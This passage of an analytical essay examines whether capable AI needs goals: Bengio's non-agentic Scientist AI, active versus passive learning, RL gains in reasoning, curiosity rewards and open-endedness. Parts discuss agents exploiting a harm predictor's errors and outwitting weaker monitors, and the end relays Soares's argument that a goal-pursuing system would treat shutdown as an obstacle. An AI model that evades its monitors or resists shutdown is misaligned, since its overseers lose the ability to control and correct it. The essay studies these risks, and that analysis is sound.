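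The paper's safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries, interacting predictors, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public statement about the paper, also mentions misuse, one-off mistakes and agents as gaps, but claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor, but a stricter guardrail withholds more answers, so there is still a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

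### Where the goals go

A common objection is that competitive systems must act to run experiments, look for information and use tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or people can do these things while the Predictor only predicts. If the Predictor is unsure about the flu drug, for example, the scaffold could search a database for more trials, rewrite the results in the usual form and add them to the question. The search must make the current answer more accurate without training the Predictor to influence the world. If a learned component chooses the searches, it should get credit only for better predictions.

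This reply moves goal pursuit out of the Predictor but doesn't remove it from the system. Choosing a search because it will probably improve the answer is goal pursuit, although the goal lasts only until the question is answered. The guardrail also selects outputs by their predicted effects, and Bengio described it in the interview as "a kind of agentic thing". *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that, similarly, when several different predictions would each come true if published, the scaffold has to choose among them instead of the Predictor.

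Moving the goals into code has an advantage, because people can read and change them there. However, Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to get proposals from an untrusted agent, whose goals would be as hard to read as those of any other model. Safety would then depend on how well the guardrail judges the proposals. The reply therefore supports the idea that one component can hold broad knowledge without goals, but not that a competitive system can do without goal pursuit altogether.

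### Turning the predictor into an agent

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, as the hospital did with a language model. The 2026 design would make this easy. They argue that a good Predictor could do what language models do, because users could ask it how likely each possible next word is.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio presented the same possibility as a strength. Developers could ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose one that is likely to achieve both. This would produce a planner whose goal was supplied by people.

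An agent that searches through many actions can find the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in 1,000 as safe, an agent that considers 10,000 harmful actions would find about ten that pass. Bengio accepts that an agent trained separately from the Predictor could exploit such errors. He proposes training one network both to choose actions and to predict harm, and discouraging it from favoring actions whose harm estimates are uncertain.

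He believes the mathematics behind the Predictor can provide the same kind of guarantee for this agent. The 2026 paper doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover agents, which LawZero describes as a subject of current research.

### Cost, timing and evidence

Bengio expects a full Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as a comparable language model, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw data. A company that used it to monitor an existing agent would need roughly twice the computing power, since it would have to train both. Wiblin pointed out that the agent could outwit a much less intelligent monitor. Bengio agreed, but he thinks a monitor can work with less computing power if it specializes in predicting harm.

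The guarantees also require developers to train the Predictor from scratch. Adapting an existing language model would be cheaper, but the proofs would no longer apply. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with help from governments. Bengio thought this would pay for a proof of concept, and that companies or governments would then have to fund a full-sized system.

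Wiblin doubted that companies would wait. He also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve current systems. If patches could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would reduce the risk four times as much as a perfect method that later removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that researchers should try both, and that even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable. He wants to speed up the engineering over the next year or two, and he accepts that early versions probably won't meet all the conditions of the proofs.

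The 2026 paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any. Bengio plans to train models from scratch with fewer than ten billion parameters, and to adapt existing models, to see whether the models deceive less without becoming less capable. Scaling up may be difficult. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the relevant methods of approximating a posterior only on specialized theories, which were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate.

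*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger safety system. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch. The Predictor can forecast the patch's likely consequences, but the larger system also needs independent verification and operational controls.

Wiblin also asked whether a system that learns this way would be good at practical work. He recalled that models from a year or two earlier knew a lot but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed much more training to become useful agents. Bengio proposed training Scientist AI on records of what other agents did and what happened next, without requiring it to learn from its own actions.

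## Whether acting teaches what watching cannot

Bengio's plan to train Scientist AI on records of other agents assumes that a learner can get from records what others learned by acting. Chai and Railton, like Pezzulo and colleagues, think a learner needs to test its expectations by acting.

The claim that a learner must act to become general can mean three things:

- Someone must intervene in the world, because undisturbed data leave some questions open.
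- The learner must choose the interventions itself.
- The learner must have goals beyond learning, such as staying alive or winning a game.

A student who reads lab reports learns from experiments that other people chose. A robot can choose its own experiments and still have no goal beyond reducing its uncertainty.

### Ten tests instead of a thousand

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that kills a bacterium. That dose is between 0 and 1 milligram, and every dose above it also works. A learner who receives results for random doses knows only that the threshold lies between the largest dose that failed and the smallest that worked. With a thousand random doses, that gap averages about 0.002 milligrams, so a guess in the middle is typically within 0.001 milligrams of the threshold.

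A learner who picks the doses can start at 0.5 milligrams, then try 0.25 if that works or 0.75 if it doesn't. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests the range is 1/1,024 of a milligram wide. In general, reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε random results but about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes as an exponential speedup. Gwern's argument that agents learn faster by selecting their own training examples relies on gains like this.

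A learner who chooses which tests to run needs fewer of them, but doesn't find out anything that a passive learner couldn't. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that someone with m possible doses can work out the results for all of them from log₂(m) + 1 tests, or 11 tests for 1,024 doses. A passive learner who received all 1,024 results would know the same, and so would anyone who read a record of the 11 tests and their results.

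The advantage also shrinks easily. If 5% of tests give the wrong result, there is a 40% chance of at least one error in ten tests, and a single error sends the search into the wrong half for good. *Active Learning* (2020) reports that choosing questions can still save effort when answers are noisy, but simple halving works badly. With two or more dimensions, such as the doses of two drugs, the learner needs about 1/ε questions in the worst case. The exponential saving usually disappears too if none of the rules the learner considers is exactly right.

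A teacher sometimes helps a learner more than the freedom to choose tests does. Suppose the drug works only in a window 0.001 milligrams wide. A failed test rules out only a tiny part of the range, so even a learner who picks the doses may need about a thousand tests to hit the window. But if the learner proposes that no dose works and a teacher names one that does, the learner can quickly find both edges of the window by repeatedly halving the gap between a dose that works and one that fails. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses intervals like this to show that asking for a counterexample can be exponentially more powerful than asking about a chosen point.

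### Finding the direction of a cause

Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients both sleep badly and are in pain, 40% have neither problem, 10% only sleep badly and 10% are only in pain. Poor sleep might cause pain, or pain might cause poor sleep. Either could produce these percentages, so someone who read a million more records with the same percentages still couldn't tell which causes which.

Researchers could settle the question with an experiment if they could decide by coin flip who sleeps well. If poor sleep causes pain, 80% of the poor sleepers and 20% of the good sleepers will still be in pain. If pain causes poor sleep, half of each group will be in pain, because the coin now determines who sleeps well. This reasoning assumes that nothing else, such as a noisy ward, causes both problems.

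Observation alone can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. Suppose flu outbreaks and staff shortages occur independently and both lengthen the queue. Among days with long queues, a shortage is more likely if there is no outbreak. Because outbreaks and shortages are unrelated overall but related once queue length is held fixed, an observer can infer that the queue is their common effect.

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) calculated how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables when observation gives no clues about those links. If researchers can randomize any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case (when N is a power of two) they need that many. If they can randomize only one variable at a time, they need N − 1.

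For eight variables, researchers could do it as follows:

1. They number the variables from 000 to 111 in binary.
2. In the first experiment they randomize the four variables whose first digit is 1. In the next two they do the same for the second and third digits.
3. In the last "experiment" they randomize nothing and only observe.

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomizes one variable and not the other. That experiment shows whether the randomized variable directly affects the other. If it doesn't, but observation shows that the two are directly linked, the effect must run the other way.

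That makes four experiments instead of seven. With 1,024 variables, researchers would need 11 experiments instead of 1,023, or 191 if they could randomize at most 16 variables at a time. The result assumes no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased samples, and enough data from each experiment. These assumptions often fail in hospitals, for example when long queues make nurses quit, which makes the queues longer.

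This is good evidence that someone has to intervene, but the learner doesn't have to choose the interventions. The schedule for the eight variables is fixed before the first result, and anyone who reads the results can work out the links. Even when researchers randomize one variable at a time, choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed in the worst case.

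### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens have to move themselves to develop visual skills. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how pairs of kittens raised in the dark spent three hours a day for eight weeks in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked could tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of being able to.

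In a follow-up, each kitten saw with one eye while walking and with the other while riding. It later passed the test only with the eye that had been open while it walked. This makes it harder to explain the original result as a general reluctance to move.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. One team suspected that the riding kittens did worse because they had paid less attention. It gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention learned to judge depth although they couldn't walk, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* also mentions the possibility that the riding kittens saw depth normally but hadn't learned to connect what they saw with their own movements.

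Held's experiments with people also suggest that choosing where to go isn't enough. People wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair or they steered it themselves. Practice at the movement they would later need seemed to be what mattered. Some later studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and by the 1970s most researchers in the debate thought that self-movement helped people adapt but wasn't essential.

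Bermejo and colleagues add that "active" covers starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring it, which experiments can easily mix up. They also distinguish three claims: that activity helps learning, that learning requires it, and that it is part of what learning is. The toy-car results count against the idea that kittens must walk to learn depth. They don't rule out a need for some other activity, since paying attention is also an activity.

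### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can learn to run experiments by studying someone else's. The simplest task has five variables, A to E, whose causal links change every round. The player has five turns to set variables and see what happens to the others, then has to make one particular variable as large as possible. An expert program generated the training data, and a network learned to predict the expert's actions without acting itself.

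In all the training rounds, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network play rounds in which changing D was the best way to raise E. The network ran the experiments, used the results and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or following correlations. In a version with ten variables, the network was told which five mattered and tested only those, even in combinations that the expert never tested in the training data.

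In a harder task, objects differed in color, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which. Here the network learned much better if it also had to predict explanations in words, such as a statement that shape determined the reward.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. They showed it four example rounds in which only two of the three features determined the reward. It could then solve rounds that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

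So a system can learn how to choose interventions before it has made any. It still had to intervene during the test, because nobody had recorded how the variables in that round were connected. The recordings were also unusually helpful because they showed an expert running well-designed experiments with only a few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim passive learning is as effective as active learning, and they expect systems with some active training to be more robust.

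Their results also make it misleading to call language models' training data "passive." The internet contains many accounts of people changing something and seeing what happened, from scientific papers to programmers' reports of fixing a bug. An experiment's results are still evidence of cause and effect for a model that only reads about them.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If acting teaches what watching can't, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems should let language models solve some that they couldn't before.

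Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model gets right at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and reinforcement learning changes the rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success per attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could solve only A.

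Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original model solved about 9% more of them when each model had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

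Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, let the student solve more problems at every number of attempts. In this comparison, the model gained abilities from studying another model's solutions but not from practice. However, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained it with reinforcement learning.

Other researchers disagree. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 project called ProRL found that longer training enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model had failed even after many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until a model can combine them in ways it couldn't before.

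On long problems, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If its accuracy on each step rises to 90%, it succeeds about 4% of the time. The model could already get each step right sometimes, but it had almost no chance of getting all 30 right in one attempt.

Experiments on small models show skills combining in this way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practiced with and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model that first learned the simple skills and then practiced combining them through reinforcement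 learning scored 36.93% on the hardest kind of new problem, compared with 10.46% when it studied worked examples of the combinations instead. Practice did better than imitation here, provided the model had already learned the simple skills.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) suggests that such gains are uncommon in released models. Yang compared 20 models with the versions they started from on physics and mathematics problems. Where the original often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from whether the model finished in time. Elsewhere, the trained model was right more often on problems that the original could already finish. Problems that the original got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting problems that only the original solved. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of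 these successes held up. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the originals had already learned to reason at length, which may have left less for the training to add.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated which decisions accounted for a small model's improvement from 10.0% to 19.3% on competition problems after reinforcement learning. They let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice of word or word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Making the original model favor its own most likely solutions more strongly brought no gain on these problems, so the training had done more than sharpen existing preferences.

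*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a problem is to what the model can already do. The model becomes more reliable at problems it sometimes solves, and it may learn new behavior on problems near the limit of its ability. It never solves problems far beyond that limit, so there is no success to reinforce.

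This dispute is a weak test of whether learners need to act, because a model that attempts a mathematics problem changes nothing in the world and learns only whether its answer was right. A chemist who mixes two liquids, by contrast, may see something that no one has written down. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" depends on that kind of learning.

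### Whether the learner needs other goals

The evidence that acting helps a learner doesn't show that the learner needs goals beyond learning. The search for the antibiotic dose has a goal, but only until the range is narrow enough. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward. The kittens that rode needed food and safety as much as the ones that walked, so those needs don't explain the difference in what they learned.

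Other goals can also interfere with learning, as when AIXI stops exploring because it expects to lose too much reward by experimenting.

The best argument for further goals is that there are far too many possible experiments to run them all. Eberhardt and colleagues start with a list of variables, but someone has to decide what goes on the list. As with judging what is relevant, someone other than the learner can set those priorities. A learner with no assigned task would need another way to choose, such as a reward for surprise or for its own progress.

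## Whether open-ended learning needs curiosity

Open-ended learning has no fixed end point, and the learner may finish any list of tasks that people write for it, so the learner must keep choosing what to examine next. Curiosity is one obvious way to choose. If it were the only way, systems would have to pursue some kind of goal while learning in order to keep getting more general.

### Output that stays new and learnable

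Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who studies a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended if its output is both:

- novel: for any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
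- learnable: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so studying more items always helps

One example is a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose that after reading 10 papers, the student would predict paper 20 with an error of 3 and paper 40 with an error of 5. If later papers keep getting harder to predict in this way, they are novel. If reading papers 11 to 19 cuts the error on paper 20 from 3 to 1, they are also learnable.

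A television that shows random dots isn't open-ended, because the observer soon learns the odds of each dot, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that jumps to an unrelated random pattern with each change of channel isn't open-ended either, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse can't learn from a series of aircraft designs that would teach an engineering student a great deal, and someone who already knew how to play Go perfectly would find nothing new in a Go program's play. Observers also decide what is interesting by choosing which prediction errors to count, as when a student reading a paper ignores its font. The definition doesn't restrict how the system works internally, so a system could meet it without being curious.

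Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, such a system does a wide range of tasks better than any person, and people gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep producing things that are new to someone who has learned to predict that dataset. They accept that a dataset could in principle teach a model to invent, but doubt that anyone could collect such a dataset efficiently, because people seldom neatly record how ideas develop.

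The argument is convincing if it means that a superhuman system must be able to invent things. The system need not do so "without end", since one that outdid every scientist for a century and then ran out of ideas would still have been superhuman. Hughes and colleagues allow for open-endedness over a limited period, and give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world and kept showing new abilities for about a month of training.

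### Three formulas for curiosity

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares two students doing their mathematics homework. This survey describes the one who finds it interesting as intrinsically motivated, and the one who wants a good grade as extrinsically motivated. For a machine, intrinsic motivation is a reward computed from the learner's own state. Designers often add it to the reward for a task:

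total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much curiosity counts.

The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues reward an agent in proportion to

‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a summary of what the agent observes after acting, and φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that summary. A network learns to produce the summary by predicting which action the agent took between two observations. The summary therefore tends to include things the agent can affect, such as a door, and leave out things like passing clouds.

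Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, rewards improvement instead. On his account, data are interesting while the learner is getting better at predicting or compressing them:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

If a learner needs 1,000 bits to describe a song and only 700 after noticing that the chorus repeats, its reward is the 300 bits saved. It gets no reward for a song it already knows by heart, or for static, which it can never compress.

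In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) classified rewards of this sort. According to *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, their knowledge-based rewards depend on how well a robot can model its surroundings, and may be proportional to how much its predictions improve. Competence-based rewards depend on what the robot can do.

The third formula comes from knowledge-seeking agents, which Laurent Orseau introduced in 2011. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines their information gain as the entropy (uncertainty, in bits) of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. These agents don't have to balance exploring against earning reward, because exploring is their only goal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, as programs, they differ from an AIXI-style agent only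 in their utility function.

Some of Orseau's earlier designs sought unpredictable observations instead. The lamp and lever example used to illustrate AIXI shows why this matters. The lamp lights half the time when the lever isn't pulled. Pulling the lever changes that to a quarter of the time under one hypothesis, which has probability 2/3, and to three quarters under the other.

| | Leave the lever alone | Pull it |
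|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 1 bit | 0.98 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.17 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise will never pull the lever, because no two-outcome event is less predictable than a fair coin. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the general problem that a rich enough source of noise can trap such agents and stop them from exploring. An agent that seeks information does pull the lever. It can't expect to gain more than 0.92 bits in total, which is its initial uncertainty about the two hypotheses, so its reward shrinks toward zero as it learns which one is true.

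### The noisy television in numbers

The same trap catches agents that learn from prediction error. Suppose an agent can watch random pictures on a television or play with a puzzle box. Its average error on the television is always 10, while its error on the box starts at 8 and halves after each session. Progress is the drop in error after a session:

| Session | Error, television | Error, box | Progress, television | Progress, box |
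|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent rewarded for error never leaves the television, because over four sessions the television yields a reward of 40 and the box yields 15. An agent rewarded for progress gets 7.5 from the box and nothing from the television. Its reward falls as it masters the box, which gives it a reason to move on.

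But real errors fluctuate. If the error on the television is 13 in one session and 7 in the next, subtraction shows progress of 6 even though the agent has learned nothing. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) deal with this by training a second network to estimate the average error that the agent's model made before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this average minus the logarithm of the current error, so lucky and unlucky sessions largely cancel out. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain.

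### Games without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can do well at some games just by trying to stay alive. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because death sent them back to the start, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well and earned little reward there.

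With the kind of summary that Pathak and colleagues used, the curious agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In a larger training run, an agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both players in Pong, the rallies eventually got so long that they broke the emulator. But curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones, in games where exploring had little to do with scoring or where they explored badly.

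Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so well because designers arrange games to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, people supplied some of the direction, and curiosity may work less well in environments that nobody designed for exploration.

Another experiment used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, but most agents with curiosity learned to reach it every time. Adding a television whose channel the agent could change slowed learning drastically, though some agents still reached the reward eventually.

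Hou and colleagues later compared several curiosity rewards in a simulated car on a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that replaced its view with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agents visited:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with Pathak's kind of summary | 90.9% | 12.8% |
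| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Rewarding progress led to somewhat less exploration in the quiet version but held up better in the noisy one. Each method had five runs and results varied widely, so the difference between 67% and 61% means little, but the drop from 90.9% to 12.8% is hard to attribute to chance.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

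Colas and colleagues (2022) describe agents that set their own goals and learn to achieve them, instead of looking for surprises from one moment to the next. Such an agent might decide to stack three blocks, judge for itself whether it succeeded, and then pick another goal at which it expects to improve. Hughes and colleagues point out that the sequence of goals can be open-ended.

Voyager (2023) does something similar in the video game Minecraft without further training its language model. The model proposes a task, writes code for it, revises the code if it fails, and saves working code in a library for later tasks. But Voyager's developers instructed the model to discover as many different things as possible, so people set the goal that guided its choice of tasks. Other researchers use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough for an agent to practice. That model learned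 what counts as interesting from human writing, so the standard still comes from people, though less directly.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, would say this misses the point. They argue that general intelligence starts with forming problems, not solving them, and that any goal fixed in advance limits how general an agent can be. They think a "universal goal" wouldn't help, because whatever the agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another.

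A reward for progress avoids the second difficulty because it favors problems from which the agent can currently learn, rather than treating all goals as equally worth pursuing. These problems change as the agent improves. Weinbaum and Veitas could correctly reply that the reward formula never changes, but a fixed formula can still lead an agent to form problems that nobody had listed.

### Novelty from outside the learner

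Biological evolution has kept producing new organisms without being curious or wanting anything. Mutation supplies the variety, and survival and reproduction determine what remains. Evolution also produced curiosity. Curiosity brings no immediate advantage, according to the survey of intrinsic motivation, but it helps animals acquire skills that do.

AlphaGo is the clearest counterexample in software. Hughes and colleagues count the series of versions it went through in training as open-ended. It found moves that experts didn't expect, and it kept finding ways to beat people who had improved by studying those moves. Its reward was for winning, not for novelty. Playing against itself kept the problem new, because each improvement gave it a stronger opponent. But the rules of Go make such a search manageable, and Hughes and colleagues don't think this kind of self-play could discover new science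 by itself.

Other systems vary the tasks instead of the opponent. AdA's training process selects tasks with high learning potential from 25 billion variants. POET (2019) pairs each agent in a population with its own terrain, makes small random changes to the terrains, and sometimes moves an agent to another terrain. Its agents eventually cross terrains that they couldn't have mastered by training on them directly. AdA's progress levels off, though, and POET will stall once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings allow.

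Language models can now propose changes to programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to edit programs, tests each new version automatically, and builds on the versions that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known before. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. Its developers keep an archive of versions and, for further editing, favor those that score well on programming tasks and have led to few new versions so far. The agent's success rate on one set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

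Absolute Zero (2025) is a borderline case, because a single model both invents programming tasks and solves them. If the model solves a share p of its attempts at a task, it gets a reward of 1 − p for proposing it, or nothing if p is 0. A task it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. This is a kind of curiosity, since the reward depends on the limits of the learner's own ability.

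The reward also has a noisy television problem. If the task were to guess the output of a program that prints a random digit, guesses would succeed about a tenth of the time, so the task would earn roughly 0.9 even though there is nothing to learn. The developers rule out such tasks by accepting only programs that give the same output every time.

In all these systems something selects what to keep or pursue, but it is often not the learner:

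| System | Source of new things | Test of what is worth keeping or pursuing | Who or what supplies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Mutation | Survival and reproduction | The environment |
| AlphaGo | Self-play | Winning | The rules of Go |
| AdA | A huge set of tasks | Learning potential | Developers |
| Burda's agents | The agent's own actions | Prediction error | Developers |
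| Voyager | A language model's proposals | Variety, as the model judges it | Developers' instructions and human text |
| AlphaEvolve | A language model's edits | Score on an automatic test | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's edits to itself | Programming scores and few descendants | Developers |
| Absolute Zero | The model's own tasks | Suitable difficulty | Developers |

### Games without instructions

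None of these systems has to find out what its designers count as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test in which players must do this without instructions. They see a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on cells. The first level is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities the test measures, and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions, partly through the agent's "own intrinsic drive". This overstates what a player has to do, which is to discover a hidden goal rather than invent one. The designers fixed how to win each game, and at release the official prompt for every model included the sentence "Your goal is to win."

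Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people can solve each game. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to win besides curiosity.

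The score for a level is the square of the human number of actions divided by the AI system's number, with a cap on the bonus for beating people. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
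| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* gives the July figure, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation considers the standard harness the fair way to compare models. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

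In earlier tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The researchers had developed their harnesses on three public games, and the foundation concluded that strategies people build in for familiar games don't carry over reliably to new ones. *VISTA* (2026) continues the research on harnesses, testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The foundation warns that the public games are easier than the private ones and that results on them don't measure progress toward AGI.

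GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that, contrary to the argument from living organisms, a system can work out what to aim for in an unfamiliar game without having a life to protect. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also suggests that its remaining difficulty was mostly managing what it had already seen, not lacking a drive to explore. The scores don't show how it learned to explore, and its training might have included a curiosity reward.

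A simple form of curiosity helped the winner of a 2025 preview contest, StochasticGoose. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and used those predictions to guide its search. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying many combinations of actions to find one that would win.

### What kind of goal curiosity is

Curiosity is one of several ways to produce novelty. AlphaGo and biological evolution did so without it. Curiosity is most useful when nobody can define a good score in advance and the learner has to gather its own data. Even then, people or a separate program can choose the tasks, as a program does for AdA.

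A curious agent pursues a goal, because it chooses actions for the information or surprise they will bring, and it may do this unsupervised for as long as it runs. But its developers wrote the formula that defines the goal. When the agent decides which puzzle to try next, it sets a subgoal, much as the warehouse robot does when it heads for its charger. The developers can also remove the reward after training and keep what the agent has learned, although some of its exploration habits may remain.

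A learner that sets its own goals in the strong sense would have to change what it counts as worth learning, not just find new examples of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own code, but its developers didn't let it rewrite the tests or the rule that decides which versions are used to produce new ones.

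## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals of its own

A curious learner has a goal because its developers rewarded curiosity, but a system might also acquire goals that nobody wrote down by getting good at long tasks. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that being able to finish long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting things.

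### Steering around obstacles

Suppose an AI system has a year to move a hospital into a new building. The builder goes bankrupt, the scanners arrive late and the city closes a road. To succeed, the system has to keep working toward the same outcome after each setback instead of switching to a different aim.

Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He doesn't think a complete plan written in advance could replace responding to surprises as they happen. If the move involves 20 surprises that could each turn out in three ways, the plan needs 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion.

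He adds that the system may not want what its developers trained it to achieve, a point Hubinger and colleagues also made about inner optimizers. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good food, warmth and friends, and they invented birth control. Anyone who tried to shut the system down would be another obstacle to getting what it wants.

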